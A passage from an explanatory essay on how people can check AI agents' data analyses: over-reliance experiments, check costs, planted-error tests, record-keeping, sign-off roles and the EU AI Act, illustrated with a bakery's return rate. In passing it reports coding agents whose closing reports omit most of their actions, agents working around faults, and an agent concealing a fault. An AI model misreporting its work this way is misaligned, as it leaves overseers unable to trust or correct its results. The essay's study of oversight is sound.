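Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, similarly propose that accountants record their own estimate before seeing the AI's. They haven't tested whether this improves judgement, and they warn that compulsory checks can become a formality and that a person's own first mistake can become an anchor. An analyst who meets the row-count box forty times a day will soon learn to type whatever it accepts. An owner who guesses that 10% of orders are returned will take a result of 10.8% as confirmation. In Kahn and colleagues' aircraft study, participants also answered before they saw any recommendation, and some still switched to the wrong answer.

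### When a check is worth the trouble

Buçinca and colleagues attribute over-reliance to mental shortcuts. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that it is largely a choice, in which people compare the effort of checking with what they stand to gain. If so, making checks easier should reduce over-reliance without forcing anyone to check.

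In five experiments, 731 people in total had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In the largest mazes (50 squares by 50), highlighting the route reduced over-reliance, presumably because following a line is much easier than solving the maze. It made no detectable difference in the small mazes or, contrary to the researchers' prediction, in the medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to check, and people who received them over-relied about as much as people who received no explanation. Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance. In one version, which only 15 people tried, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody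 followed the AI's mistakes.

The maze explanations were unusually helpful because they made every mistake visible. When an agent misreads a question, the error may not be visible. The maze results are therefore stronger evidence for displays that reveal faults, such as row counts before and after a join, than for explanations in general.

A check pays when the chance of an error, times the chance of finding it, times the loss avoided exceeds the cost of checking, or $e \times d \times L > c$. That simple rule leaves out the time lost to false alarms. If $f$ is the chance that the check flags a right answer and $w$ the cost of investigating that false alarm, the condition becomes

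$$e \times d \times L > c + (1-e) \times f \times w.$$

Suppose the agent tells a bakery's owner how many biscuit tins to order for Christmas, and such figures are wrong 4% of the time. Comparing the figure with last year's sales takes ten minutes, worth $5, and catches half the errors. It also raises a false alarm on 10% of correct figures, and each false alarm wastes an hour, worth $30. If a wrong order would cost $1,000, the check is worth 0.04 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $20 and costs $5 + 0.96 × 0.1 × $30 = $7.88, so she should do it. For a smaller order, where a mistake would cost $300, the check is worth only $6 and she can reasonably skip it. If the notebook displayed last year's sales beside the new figure, the comparison might take two minutes instead of ten. The check would then cost $3.88 and be worth doing even for the smaller order.

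However, people rarely know these quantities. Someone who seldom checks finds few errors and may conclude that there are few to find. The loss may also fall on someone else. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that decides how much human checking skill to keep in case its automatic checker fails. With the paper's invented numbers, an organisation that bears all the harm from errors keeps enough skill to catch 50% of them when the checker first fails, while one that bears 30% of the harm keeps enough to catch 23%. A consultant whose client will act on the report has a similar incentive to check too little, and making checks faster won't fully correct it.

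### Prompts that question the agent's suggestions

Some interfaces show criticisms of the agent's proposal to prompt the reviewer to think. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) call these criticisms "provocations" in *It makes you think*. They asked 24 spreadsheet users to shortlist either charities to fund or films for a family evening, using AI-suggested criteria. Half saw a one- or two-sentence critique beside each criterion. For example, a criterion that favoured detailed funding proposals came with a reminder that detail does not guarantee success.

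Participants' comments suggested that the provocations made them think more critically. Their shortlists also varied more, a possible sign that they were using their own judgement, but the difference was not statistically significant. The differences in how often people reflected aloud and how much they trusted the AI were not significant either. There was no correct shortlist, so the study couldn't measure accuracy.

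*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts meant to reduce over-reliance, though on writing tasks rather than data analysis. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five tasks, such as summarising product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted fault that carried over into the draft. One group had to say what the AI had assumed at one step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both prompts, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

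People who had to identify an assumption accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the "what if" question accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Answering both prompts did not help more than answering one. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, so asking users what they like is a risky way to choose a design.

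As published, a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants shows lower odds of an accurate judgement in the assumptions group than in the control group. But it also shows participants doing better on the faulty drafts, when they actually did worse, so the paper may have swapped right and wrong answers. If so, the assumptions group had higher odds of an accurate judgement than the group with no prompt. The study needs a correction or a repeat before anyone builds on it.

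Asking about assumptions seems well suited to data analysis, since so many errors begin with one. The bakery's owner can answer "What does each row of the returns table represent?" but would probably just click past a generic "Have you considered the assumptions?" In *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, von Davier and Forlizzi (2026) favour questions tailored to the subject and the user's expertise, drawing on observations and user feedback from two prototypes, one for interpreting art and one for privacy.

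### Displaying uncertainty

If an agent could indicate which of its answers were doubtful, reviewers could concentrate on those. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) cites several earlier experiments in which conveying uncertainty reduced people's reliance on language models. But relying less helps only if people reject wrong answers more often than right ones.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, found that the effect of uncertainty displays depends on what they mark as uncertain. Marking individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at detecting its errors. Marking the relationships the AI asserted led people to click fewer links, do fewer web searches, and report relying more on the AI. Marking relationships or the whole answer also made people less confident in their own final answers.

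If an agent shades one doubtful sentence in a report, the unshaded sentences look safer than before, because people may treat the shading as a completed check. Citations can have a similar effect, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that they can raise trust even when they support a claim poorly.

The uncertainty estimates shown to users may also be poor. Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable uncertainty estimates for language models remain difficult to compute, and in Rewolinski and colleagues' tests, an agent's estimates of how its results would vary were least informative on shuffled data. An agent that has mistaken tins for orders can still report 10.8% with high confidence. For the bakery, "5.0% to 7.0%, because 20 tins have no order number" is more useful than "85% confident", since the owner can ask about the tins.

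### A second model as critic

Asking another model to criticise an analysis takes little effort, and the best systems find many errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, because they missed different errors.

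The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Such omissions matter in data analysis. A critic reading the bakery's notebook would have a fair chance of detecting that the join duplicates orders, but would be less likely to detect that 200 wholesale orders are missing, because the filter that removed them is no longer in the notebook.

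Litvak did not count false alarms, so the figure of 93 doesn't show that pooling critics is practical. A reviewer who receives every complaint from every system might have to read hundreds and would start to skim.

Critics can also share the agent's mistaken premise. Gan and Gan point out that a human reviewer and a second model may both rely on the same incorrect reference material. If a note in the bakery's files describes each row of the returns table as an order, the agent, the critic and a new employee could all agree on the wrong rate. Using another company's model as the critic wouldn't help. The risk is presumably greater when a model checks its own work, as most data science agents do, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026).

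Human experts seem to contribute something different from AI. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One said the AI reviews were very good on technical matters, while the human reviews made points that "can only come from years of experience".

A detailed critique can also narrow the issues a human reviewer considers. In a small trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a machine learning paper with the help of an AI-generated critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings can't establish much, but we would expect similar scores if the critique led everyone to consider the same issues. Analysts could reduce this risk by writing down their own concerns before reading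 the critique.

### Planted errors and practice

To test whether a company's reviewers catch mistakes, Gan and Gan propose inserting known errors, such as an inappropriate statistical test or a reversed sign, into analyses that someone has already verified, and mixing these with clean analyses. They haven't tried it on data analysts.

The clean analyses show how often a reviewer objects to correct work. Gan and Gan use a standard measure of how well someone tells the two apart,

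$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where the hit rate is the share of planted errors the reviewer catches, the false-alarm rate is the share of clean analyses she rejects, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose Ana catches 50% of the errors and rejects 5% of the clean work, while Ben catches 79% and rejects 20%. Both score about 1.6. Ben has no sharper eye for errors and is simply quicker to object. With 100 faulty and 100 clean analyses, the score has a standard error of about 0.25, so a company would need a lot of test material to tell similar reviewers apart.

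A test with planted errors measures only whether reviewers catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems are likely to make errors that don't resemble human ones and that reviewers may struggle to identify. If so, a reviewer could do well on a test built from typical human errors and still miss an agent's mistakes. Mistakes collected from real agent runs would make better test material. The planted errors also have to be real errors. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether models can spot flaws inserted into experiment designs, has human reviewers choose the sounder of two designs and then judge whether the inserted flaw was fair and consequential. Anyone who plants errors in business reports also needs a reliable way to remove them before anyone acts on the reports.

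Training is harder to assess. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which cognitive forcing at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did. If reviewers lose skills they don't use, practising the task may help more than lessons about bias. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced an AI aid and in 22.4% afterwards. Because the study was observational, differences in patients or effort may explain some of the drop.

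Other professions already require practice. American rules bar airline pilots from flying passengers unless they have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Gan and Gan suggest adapting this idea for people who check AI's work, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests, and supervision for anyone who falls short. The proposal would cost money because analysts would spend paid hours on work a machine could do faster. Counting hours could also become a formality.

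In Gan and Gan's model, organisations with better automatic checkers catch fewer errors when the checker first fails, because better checkers make human skill seem less worth paying for. With the best checker, the hypothetical organisation catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works and 21.5% when it first fails. With the weakest checker, it catches 86.8% and 75.0%.

Software can also encourage people to practise while they use an assistant. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that feedback prompting learners to reflect on how they were working led them to hand fewer problems to a language model. However, the learners were practising fractions, which is very different from reviewing an analysis.

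### The pair against the better of the two

An intervention can reduce over-reliance and still leave the person and the AI performing worse together than one of them would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

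People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. They did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, performed better alone in the same experiment, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The AI therefore helped people on average, but assigning the whole task to the better performer would have produced better results.

The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks:

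| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. Displaying explanations or the AI's confidence did not significantly change how well the human-AI pairs performed, which fits the mixed results for those interventions.

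The comparison sets a slightly too high standard for the pairs, because the better of two measured scores tends to be inflated by luck, especially in small experiments. The analysis also covers only measured performance on tasks that each party could do alone. An agent working alone can't know that the bakery gives customers 30 days to return an order unless somebody has written it down.

Most of these experiments predate current AI systems, but newer ones show the same pattern. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and combine experiments on generative AI from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations. The agents may have misread some papers,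 and the researchers' own checks were small.

A 2024 analysis found that human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, and just three of the experiments had divided the work in advance. In more than 95% of the systems covered, the AI advised on a whole decision and a person made the final choice, which is also how most analysts now use agents. A bakery owner, for example, could leave the joins and arithmetic to the agent and decide for herself what counts as a return. Software would have to check the joins, because she would no longer be looking at them.

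## Records, sign-off and responsibility

By January, the bakery's owner has traced the 20 unlabelled tins, the 30-day return period has ended for all of November's customers, and the final return rate is 7.4%. She wants to put this figure in a loan application. Because the bank will be relying on a figure that an agent calculated and one person checked, she first asks her bookkeeper to check it too, and how much he can check depends on which records she kept.

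### What to keep

To repeat the analysis, the bookkeeper needs the data as it was, the code and the software that ran it. To judge it, he also needs to know what the owner asked, what else the agent tried and what she changed. A saved chat and a saved notebook each preserve part of this. Products differ, but this is roughly what to expect without extra effort:

| What to keep | Saved chat | Saved notebook |
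|---|---|---|
| The request and follow-up questions | Yes | Only if someone copies them in |
| The version of the data | The uploaded file, for as long as the service keeps it | A file name or query, which may return different data later |
| The code | Usually, behind each answer | The latest version of each cell |
| The environment | Rarely | Often the language version, rarely the versions of added packages |
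| The model version | Sometimes a product name | No |
| Analyses tried and dropped | Those from the same conversation | Only those still on the page |
| Human edits | Corrections typed as messages | The edited text, but not who edited it |
| Approvals | In some products, clicks at approval gates | No |

Only the chat would still contain the leftover filter, but the notebook is easier to rerun because the bookkeeper would have to copy the code out of the chat one answer at a time. Asking the agent the same question again is no substitute for rerunning the code. Hackett (2026) notes in *AI in analytics*, an article for chartered accountants, that generative AI may not give the same output for the same input. The owner should keep the chat, the notebook and a dated copy of the two tables.

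Dropped analyses are easy to lose and hard to reconstruct. An m-value might later show that a figure is unusual, but not how the agent came to report it. *How to stay in control when doing EDA with coding agents* (Ma, 2026) recommends keeping a journal during exploratory data analysis. Ma has seen colleagues do a week and a half of work in half a day, and at that speed few people will remember what they rejected.

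Published research agents often have incomplete records too. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that automate parts of research. They found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the execution traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run. (A seed is the starting number that makes a program's random choices repeatable.)

Photoroom, which makes photo-editing software, has its agents build the record as they work. According to Photoroom's *The Insights Factory*, each investigation has a single text file. A person writes the first part with an AI's help, naming an owner accountable for the answer, the decision it will inform, the result that would justify action, and the point at which to stop. Agents then work through six to ten small tasks, recording their findings and any change of plan in a logbook and saving their database queries in separate files. A person reads the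 raw findings before an agent writes the conclusion, and the approved version is saved as a dated copy that nobody changes.

This logbook is a good record, but the agents write most of it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that coding agents' closing reports leave out most of their actions, so a logbook may have gaps too. Many databases keep their own query history, and comparing it with the logbook would show whether the logbook is missing any queries.

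Someone also has to read the record. One of Photoroom's investigations ran about 123 queries, and the company says people typically spend roughly fifteen minutes framing a question and a few minutes reviewing the answer. A five-minute review of that investigation would allow less than three seconds per query, so the reviewer must be judging the findings without reading most of the SQL. Juliette Duizabo, Photoroom's head of data, would like to open the system to the whole company, and calls verification the hardest part. Analysts who doubt a result can read the SQL, but Duizabo doesn't have a good way for colleagues who can't read it to check results.

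### Separating the analyst from the checker

British government analysts have detailed rules about who checks what. *The AQuA Book* (2025), from the Government Analysis Function, defines four roles:

- The commissioner asks for the analysis and accepts it as fit for purpose.
- The analyst designs it, carries it out and tests it.
- The assurer checks it independently.
- The approver examines the evidence of checking and signs the work off.

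One person may fill several roles on a small job, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people. A team can fill a role, but one individual must be accountable for it.

The bakery's owner is the commissioner. Because she directed the agent, she is also the analyst, so under these rules she can't be the assurer, however carefully she read the agent's code. Her review isn't independent even though the agent wrote the code, because she framed the question and accepted the definitions, and she will probably overlook any mistake in them a second time. The bookkeeper can be the assurer. He may use a second agent to help, but the assurer must be an accountable person.

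The approver doesn't have to recalculate anything. Her signature confirms that the checks were adequate, so it is only as reliable as those checks. *The AQuA Book* calls for an assurance statement that describes the checks and the known limitations, including any checks the team had no time for. It also calls for logs of assumptions and decisions that record who made each one, when and why, and who signed it off. In the bakery's log, "an order counts as returned if the customer sends back any tin" would have the owner's name beside it. Without the log, the only record of that rule might be a line of code that nobody remembers choosing.

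The book mostly treats AI as a black box, a model whose workings people can't easily see, and relies more on experts to validate the outputs. This approach suits a model that predicts demand for school places. People can read and test the code that an agent writes, so the book's ordinary rules for code probably suit it better.

These rules also apply to people who don't think of themselves as analysts. *Quality assurance maturity model*, a companion guide updated in September 2025, covers government analysis by anyone, "whether they are an analyst or not". That would include an official who asks a chatbot for a figure before a meeting. Best Practice and Impact's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that one-off outputs often become evidence for important policy decisions. More specific advice is still to come. In *Supporting the adoption of AI in government statistics*, Lester reports that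 government statisticians set up an AI steering group at the start of 2026 and that another group is reviewing the existing guidance.

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, lists the human in the loop among the possible sources of error in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) for auditors. An auditor who decides whether an agent should continue may misunderstand the task, lack technical knowledge or show automation bias, and the output may suffer. The guidance also distinguishes a deficient output from a sound one that someone misuses. For example, the bakery's 7.4% may be correct, but it includes orders that customers only partly returned, so the bank would misuse it by reading it as the share of sales refunded. The owner should therefore send the definition with the number.

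Hackett applies the auditors' saying "If it's not on the file, it didn't happen" to analytics. She recommends that someone who didn't build an analysis test it and write down the results. If people keep using the analysis, they should review it every six months or whenever something relevant changes.

### Checks before release

The bookkeeper starts by running the notebook in a fresh environment on the dated copy of the tables. If he gets 7.4%, the record is complete enough to reproduce the figure, though the figure may still be wrong. *The AQuA Book* sensibly allows inexact matches for methods with random steps.

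He can also compare the analysis with a plan, if one exists. *The AQuA Book* has the analyst write down the method and intended checks, and the commissioner sign them off, before the analysis begins. The team can change the plan later but must document the changes. Agents make such a plan less convincing, because an analyst can try an analysis in two minutes and then write a "plan" to match it. A plan is much better evidence if it predates the data. The bakery's owner could have defined a returned order in October, before any November sales.

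Next, he can recompute the key figure another way. Matsen Group's *Writing scientific code using agents* (2025) recommends comparing a component with a very slow but obviously correct second version. The group also recommends that a scientific analysis stop at the first sign of unexpected input, which would expose many of the faults that agents otherwise work around. Linacre's *Data Science in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a similar comparison for a function that an agent had converted from one programming language to another. Linacre had the agent run both versions on thousands of words and confirm that the results were identical.

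Unlike Linacre, who had a trusted function to compare against, the bakery has no trusted return rate. If the bookkeeper reads the owner's code first, he may copy her definitions and confirm only her arithmetic. It would be better to give him the question and the two tables, and show him the code once he has his own answer. With only 74 returned orders, he could count the return slips by hand.

Sometimes a checker raises an objection that nobody can resolve before the deadline. Huang and colleagues propose a record in which every objection must receive one of three outcomes before sign-off: addressed, accepted with a reason, or decision withheld. They illustrate it with an invented loan portfolio of 1,000,000, a 3% chance of default and a 40% loss on each default. The expected loss is 1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.40 = 12,000. The record includes this result but marks the conclusion that 12,000 is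 an adequate allowance as withheld, because nobody has established whether the forecasts behind it are sound. This keeps readers from mistaking a correct calculation for a professional judgement. The procedure is untested, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that "an auditable process can still produce poor judgments".

Few analyses need all of these checks. *The AQuA Book* scales checking to the complexity of the work and to the business risk, which combines the likelihood of an error with its consequences. A simple, minor analysis may need only the analyst's own tests and some formal independent review, while a complex and risky one may need outside experts. New methods need more checking, as does old work reused for a new purpose. For example, the return rate was first calculated to answer a casual question, so using it in the loan application is a reason to check it again.

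Practitioners who work with agents tend to ask instead how easily they could detect a mistake. Linacre delegates larger tasks when he has a stronger way to verify the result. In *The Agentic Data Science Research Lab*, hugobowne recommends automating procedural work with clear success criteria but keeping people involved in judgements such as which business question to answer. In the same article, Thomas Wiecki of the consultancy PyMC Labs describes a system that runs several defensible analyses in parallel and shows a data scientist where the answers differ.

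The two approaches can conflict. A payroll calculation has high stakes, but software can check it against known totals. The farm cooperative's choice between yield per hectare and yield per dollar also had high stakes, and no test could settle it. If reviewers have only an hour, they should spend most of it on high-stakes choices that no test can settle.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to over-rely on the output. Under Article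 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Making overseers aware of automation bias is a modest goal, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't prevent it. An on-screen reminder may therefore meet the legal requirement without helping anyone catch an error. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to be effective, but it doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch.

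Providers don't yet have to comply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk obligations that had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The delay is partly meant to give companies time to receive technical standards and guidelines on how to comply.

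Whether a data analysis tool is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas covered. Analysis of the bakery's return rate falls outside all of them. If the bank used an agent to score the creditworthiness of individual applicants, the agent would probably be high-risk. The Act's credit category covers only natural persons, so it would not apply to a loan to a company. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks from the high-risk category, such as tidying a file before a person assesses it, unless the system profiles individuals.

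General-purpose products complicate this. If an employer uses a spreadsheet analysis agent to rank job applicants, and the company selling the agent never intended that use, the employer can take on the provider's obligations, including those in Article 14. If an analyst uses an ordinary coding agent to build a model that scores applicants, the model could be high-risk even if the agent is not.

### Accountability or blame

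*The AQuA Book* and Article 14 both depend on people who can examine a system's work and reject it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green argues that people often can't do this. He reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and compared them with evidence that people are poor at judging algorithmic advice. He concludes that the policies create a false sense of security, make flawed algorithms look acceptable, and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability by blaming the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

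The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already called that person's position the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers. An analyst with five minutes to approve 123 queries is in a similar position.

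Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review the proposal and reject it. For data analysis, the equivalent might be to test reviewers with planted errors before a company relies on their signatures. *The AQuA Book* describes a similar exercise at the British energy department, where staff in training sessions examine a sabotaged model.

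Others accept much of the evidence but still want human overseers. The legal scholar Johann Laux, in an article on "institutionalised distrust" (2023), agrees that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes designing institutions on that assumption, with checks on the overseers. Huang and colleagues defend requiring a responsible human signatory on the grounds that an AI system bears no professional liability. They treat this requirement as a decision about who must answer for a conclusion, and separate it from whether the signatory makes the conclusion more accurate, which is a question for experiments.

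That distinction resolves part of the dispute, because Green's evidence is about whether people catch errors and doesn't show that nobody should be answerable. But the evidence undermines an organisation's claim that a signature proves quality. It also comes largely from people using algorithmic advice to make decisions, often about individuals such as defendants. A reviewer of a data analysis may have days to work, and can rerun the code or recompute the figure. The critique applies most strongly where a reviewer is given a finished report and a deadline, and asked to click Approve.

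It is fair to hold the bookkeeper responsible for the 7.4% if he had the tables, enough time, the skill to use them and the freedom to say no. If the owner gave him only the agent's summary on the morning the application was due, most of the responsibility is hers, whoever signed. If the agent concealed a fault that no reasonable check would have found, the company that built it bears some of the responsibility. A good record helps distinguish these cases by showing what information each person had and when.

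An organisation can also answer for a mistake without blaming an individual. After England's Department for Education miscalculated school funding for 2024–25, it investigated why its quality assurance had missed the error, then commissioned and published an independent review. According to *The AQuA Book*, the reviewers praised the team for taking responsibility.
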